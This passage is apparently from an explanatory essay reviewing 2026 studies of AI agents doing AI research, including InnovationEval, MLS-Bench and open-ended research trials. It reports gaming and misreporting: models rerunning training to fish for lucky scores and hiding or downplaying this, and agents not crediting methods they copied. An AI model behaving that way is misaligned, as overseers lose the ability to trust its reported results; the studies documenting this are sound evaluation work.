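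Sol was the only one of the two to improve on the existing method, apparently by copying earlier techniques it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its technique made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Epoch put Fable's result at about 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

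Both models claimed more than this. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would eventually make a useless technique look good. If the results of such runs typically vary by 1 point around their average, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above it. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights). Its final report mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some measurements. Sol's report did not mention them.

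The models also explained at length how their techniques worked, although the techniques did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on in their reasoning. Few of these statements were directly false. But a company using such an agent would need somebody to check all of its results, which would take much of the time the agent saved.

These results cover one training method and two models. Epoch also chose SDPO after its inventors had shown that it worked, and most research projects don't produce anything as good. A human team with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might have failed too. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

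### Having the idea and carrying it out

While Epoch was preparing its results, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Both were trained on more recent text, which probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. The task should have been much easier for them because they no longer had to invent the method.

Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, an existing training method. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" but never told Epoch that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments and submitted something else. In a separate test, Epoch gave the older Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the three models matched the score that SDPO's inventors achieved.

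These models' failure suggests that ideas are not the only bottleneck. A published idea still takes a good deal of work to get running well. Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO trains much more stably with two adjustments, one of which makes the teacher change more slowly than the student. Without such details, a correct idea can look like a bad one. When an experiment fails, an agent that knows the method has worked for other people has good reason to suspect its own code first, but Fable 5.1 did not persist long enough to find out whether its code was at fault. Prime Intellect saw the same weakness in the speedrun, where weaker models dropped good ideas after a single bad result.

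### Inventing methods in 140 tasks

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tested invention much more broadly, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. An agent receives a working program and may change only one part, such as the optimizer. It also receives the complete code of at least three human-designed methods for that part. Limits on model size prevent the agent from winning simply by making the model bigger.

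A method scores 0 if it matches the worst human method and 50 if it matches the best. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the benchmark combines their scores with a geometric mean, which favours methods that work in every setting. For example, if there were only two settings, a method that scored 90 on one and 10 on the other would get √(90 × 10) = 30, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

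| Source of the method | All areas, first test | All areas, final | Language models, final | Optimization and theory, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | – | 42.6 | 43.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 41.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 38.1 | 29.9 |

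The best human methods average less than 50 because different methods do best on different measures. An agent could have scored 42.6 by submitting the best human method for each task, so on average the agents' own methods were worse than the code they started with. But three of the five models beat the human methods on optimization and theory, and Gemini matched them on language models, the area closest to self-improvement.

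Lyu and colleagues gave the agents more knowledge through web search, textbook theory or detailed explanations of the human methods. The gains were modest, and the agents could do as well by trying again. In another experiment, on five tasks in training language models, the agents could decide how to divide their computing between small trial models and larger ones. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents know enough, but are poor at turning what they know into testable hypotheses and at choosing which tests to run.

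Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly combined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. But the agents could take only 20 actions and run only three tests per task, and all five models are older than the ones in InnovationEval. Current models would probably score higher.

### Two research questions without a score

MLS-Bench and InnovationEval both give the agent a score to raise, but in much of AI research, people first have to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the central questions of two papers that were finished but not yet public, so that no agent could look up the results. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was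 how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data of an unfamiliar kind.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed its papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

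The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas.

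The agents' work began to go wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. It then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

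A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper, reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Since both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

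Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it too reported a negative result honestly. The same model concealed its repeated runs in InnovationEval, perhaps because InnovationEval rewarded a higher number. Sol's paper had much the same faults as Claude's.

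Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, with far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They published the reviews and much of the other evidence so that others could check their work.

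### Asking Claude to repair the scaffold

Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues tried the experiment with Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning and got worse results. They then gave Claude Fable 5 the pilot results, a full log of the agent's actions and the scaffold's documentation, and asked it to change the scaffold to prevent the same failures.

Fable had all the access it needed, and the scaffold was ordinary code and text. But Fable made sweeping changes based on a single run, and added and removed rules without any clear pattern. The researchers judged that none of these changes addressed the main problems.

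The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did better at a similar job, with weaker models. They could test each change on dozens of programming tasks and discard the many that failed. Here, one test would have taken days, cost thousands of dollars, and required a person to judge the resulting research paper. Fable had to work out from one example which failures were typical, and it could not have settled that without more evidence, even with full access to the code.

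Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues. These limits may have contributed to this failure and to Fable 5's poor result in InnovationEval, though it had the best result of any model in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

### Where AI researchers have beaten people

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's experiment on supervising a stronger model. Its agents far outperformed two researchers, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

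*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later study in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users who try to get around its safety rules. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model with it and measured the result on public safety tests, while also trying to preserve the model's general ability. The agents' best methods worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

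The comparison is a bit unfair, because it sets the best of many automated attempts against people who had one working day. But the results held up outside the tests the agents had optimized for, which is where the earlier experiment was weakest.

The amount of compute each test takes probably explains much of the contrast with InnovationEval. Chen and colleagues' agents trained their model for about half an hour on one chip, so 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 6,000 attempts. Many of the training runs in the SDPO paper took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours. If the runs in InnovationEval were similar, the same 3,000 GPU-hours would allow only 125. An agent with so few attempts needs much better judgement about what to try than one that can be wrong thousands of times and still succeed.

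That judgement is improving, since newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step. But choosing one step within an already defined problem is easier than recognizing that days of work have been heading in the wrong direction, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do.

### Measuring a whole laboratory

Experiments on single tasks can't show how much AI speeds up the company that uses it, and companies' own statements can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a short prompt, found suitable settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. This probably saved OpenAI's researchers much work, but running a training script is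 different from inventing a training method. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In the announcement, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, the company wrote that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

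Google DeepMind tried to measure progress and found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and its own greater investment.

The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug later models. It also cites the company's safety report on Argon, which found that AI did most of the work on about 44% of code changes in April and 91% in September, but that about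 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

Both statements may be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, a company could depend heavily on AI just to keep progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, but the trend would show no speed-up. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and faster releases don't necessarily mean that the models' abilities are growing faster. The October finding is the better evidence on speed because it rests on a measurement.

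In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid gains where progress is easy to verify, such as making existing systems cheaper to run. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in general, because the parts of research that agents can't speed up would limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much of the work agents can speed up, or whether open-ended research is essential to building better models.

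### Missing self-knowledge or missing judgement

In InnovationEval, Sol and Fable were training a smaller model, not trying to improve themselves. They knew no more about that model than a human researcher with the same code and logs would have. Completely understanding their own weights would have helped only if it had taught them something about how language models in general learn.

A language model might have noticed the idea behind SDPO in its own behavior, since models often recognize their mistakes after reading an error message. Agents such as Sol and Fable rely on this ability whenever they fix their own code. They had very probably read about it too, because researchers had been publishing work on it for years before Hübotter and colleagues turned it into a training method. The agents had the knowledge they needed but didn't see how they could use it.

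The failures in Kirgis and colleagues' study also look mostly like poor research judgement. The agents had read accurate criticisms of their papers but did not act on the important ones. The researchers disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, short-sightedness or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. A lack of self-knowledge cannot explain the inflated scores in InnovationEval either, because both models understood what they were doing when they repeated their runs.

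The agents did seem to lack one kind of self-knowledge, a sense of how much they could do in the time they had. Both of Claude's runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Sol made the opposite mistake, using up its money in little more than two days with almost 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long things take from human writing, and don't account for an agent's ability to reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. A developer could measure an agent's working speed and put it in the instructions, but that might not be enough, because Claude could already check its remaining time and money at any point, and often did.
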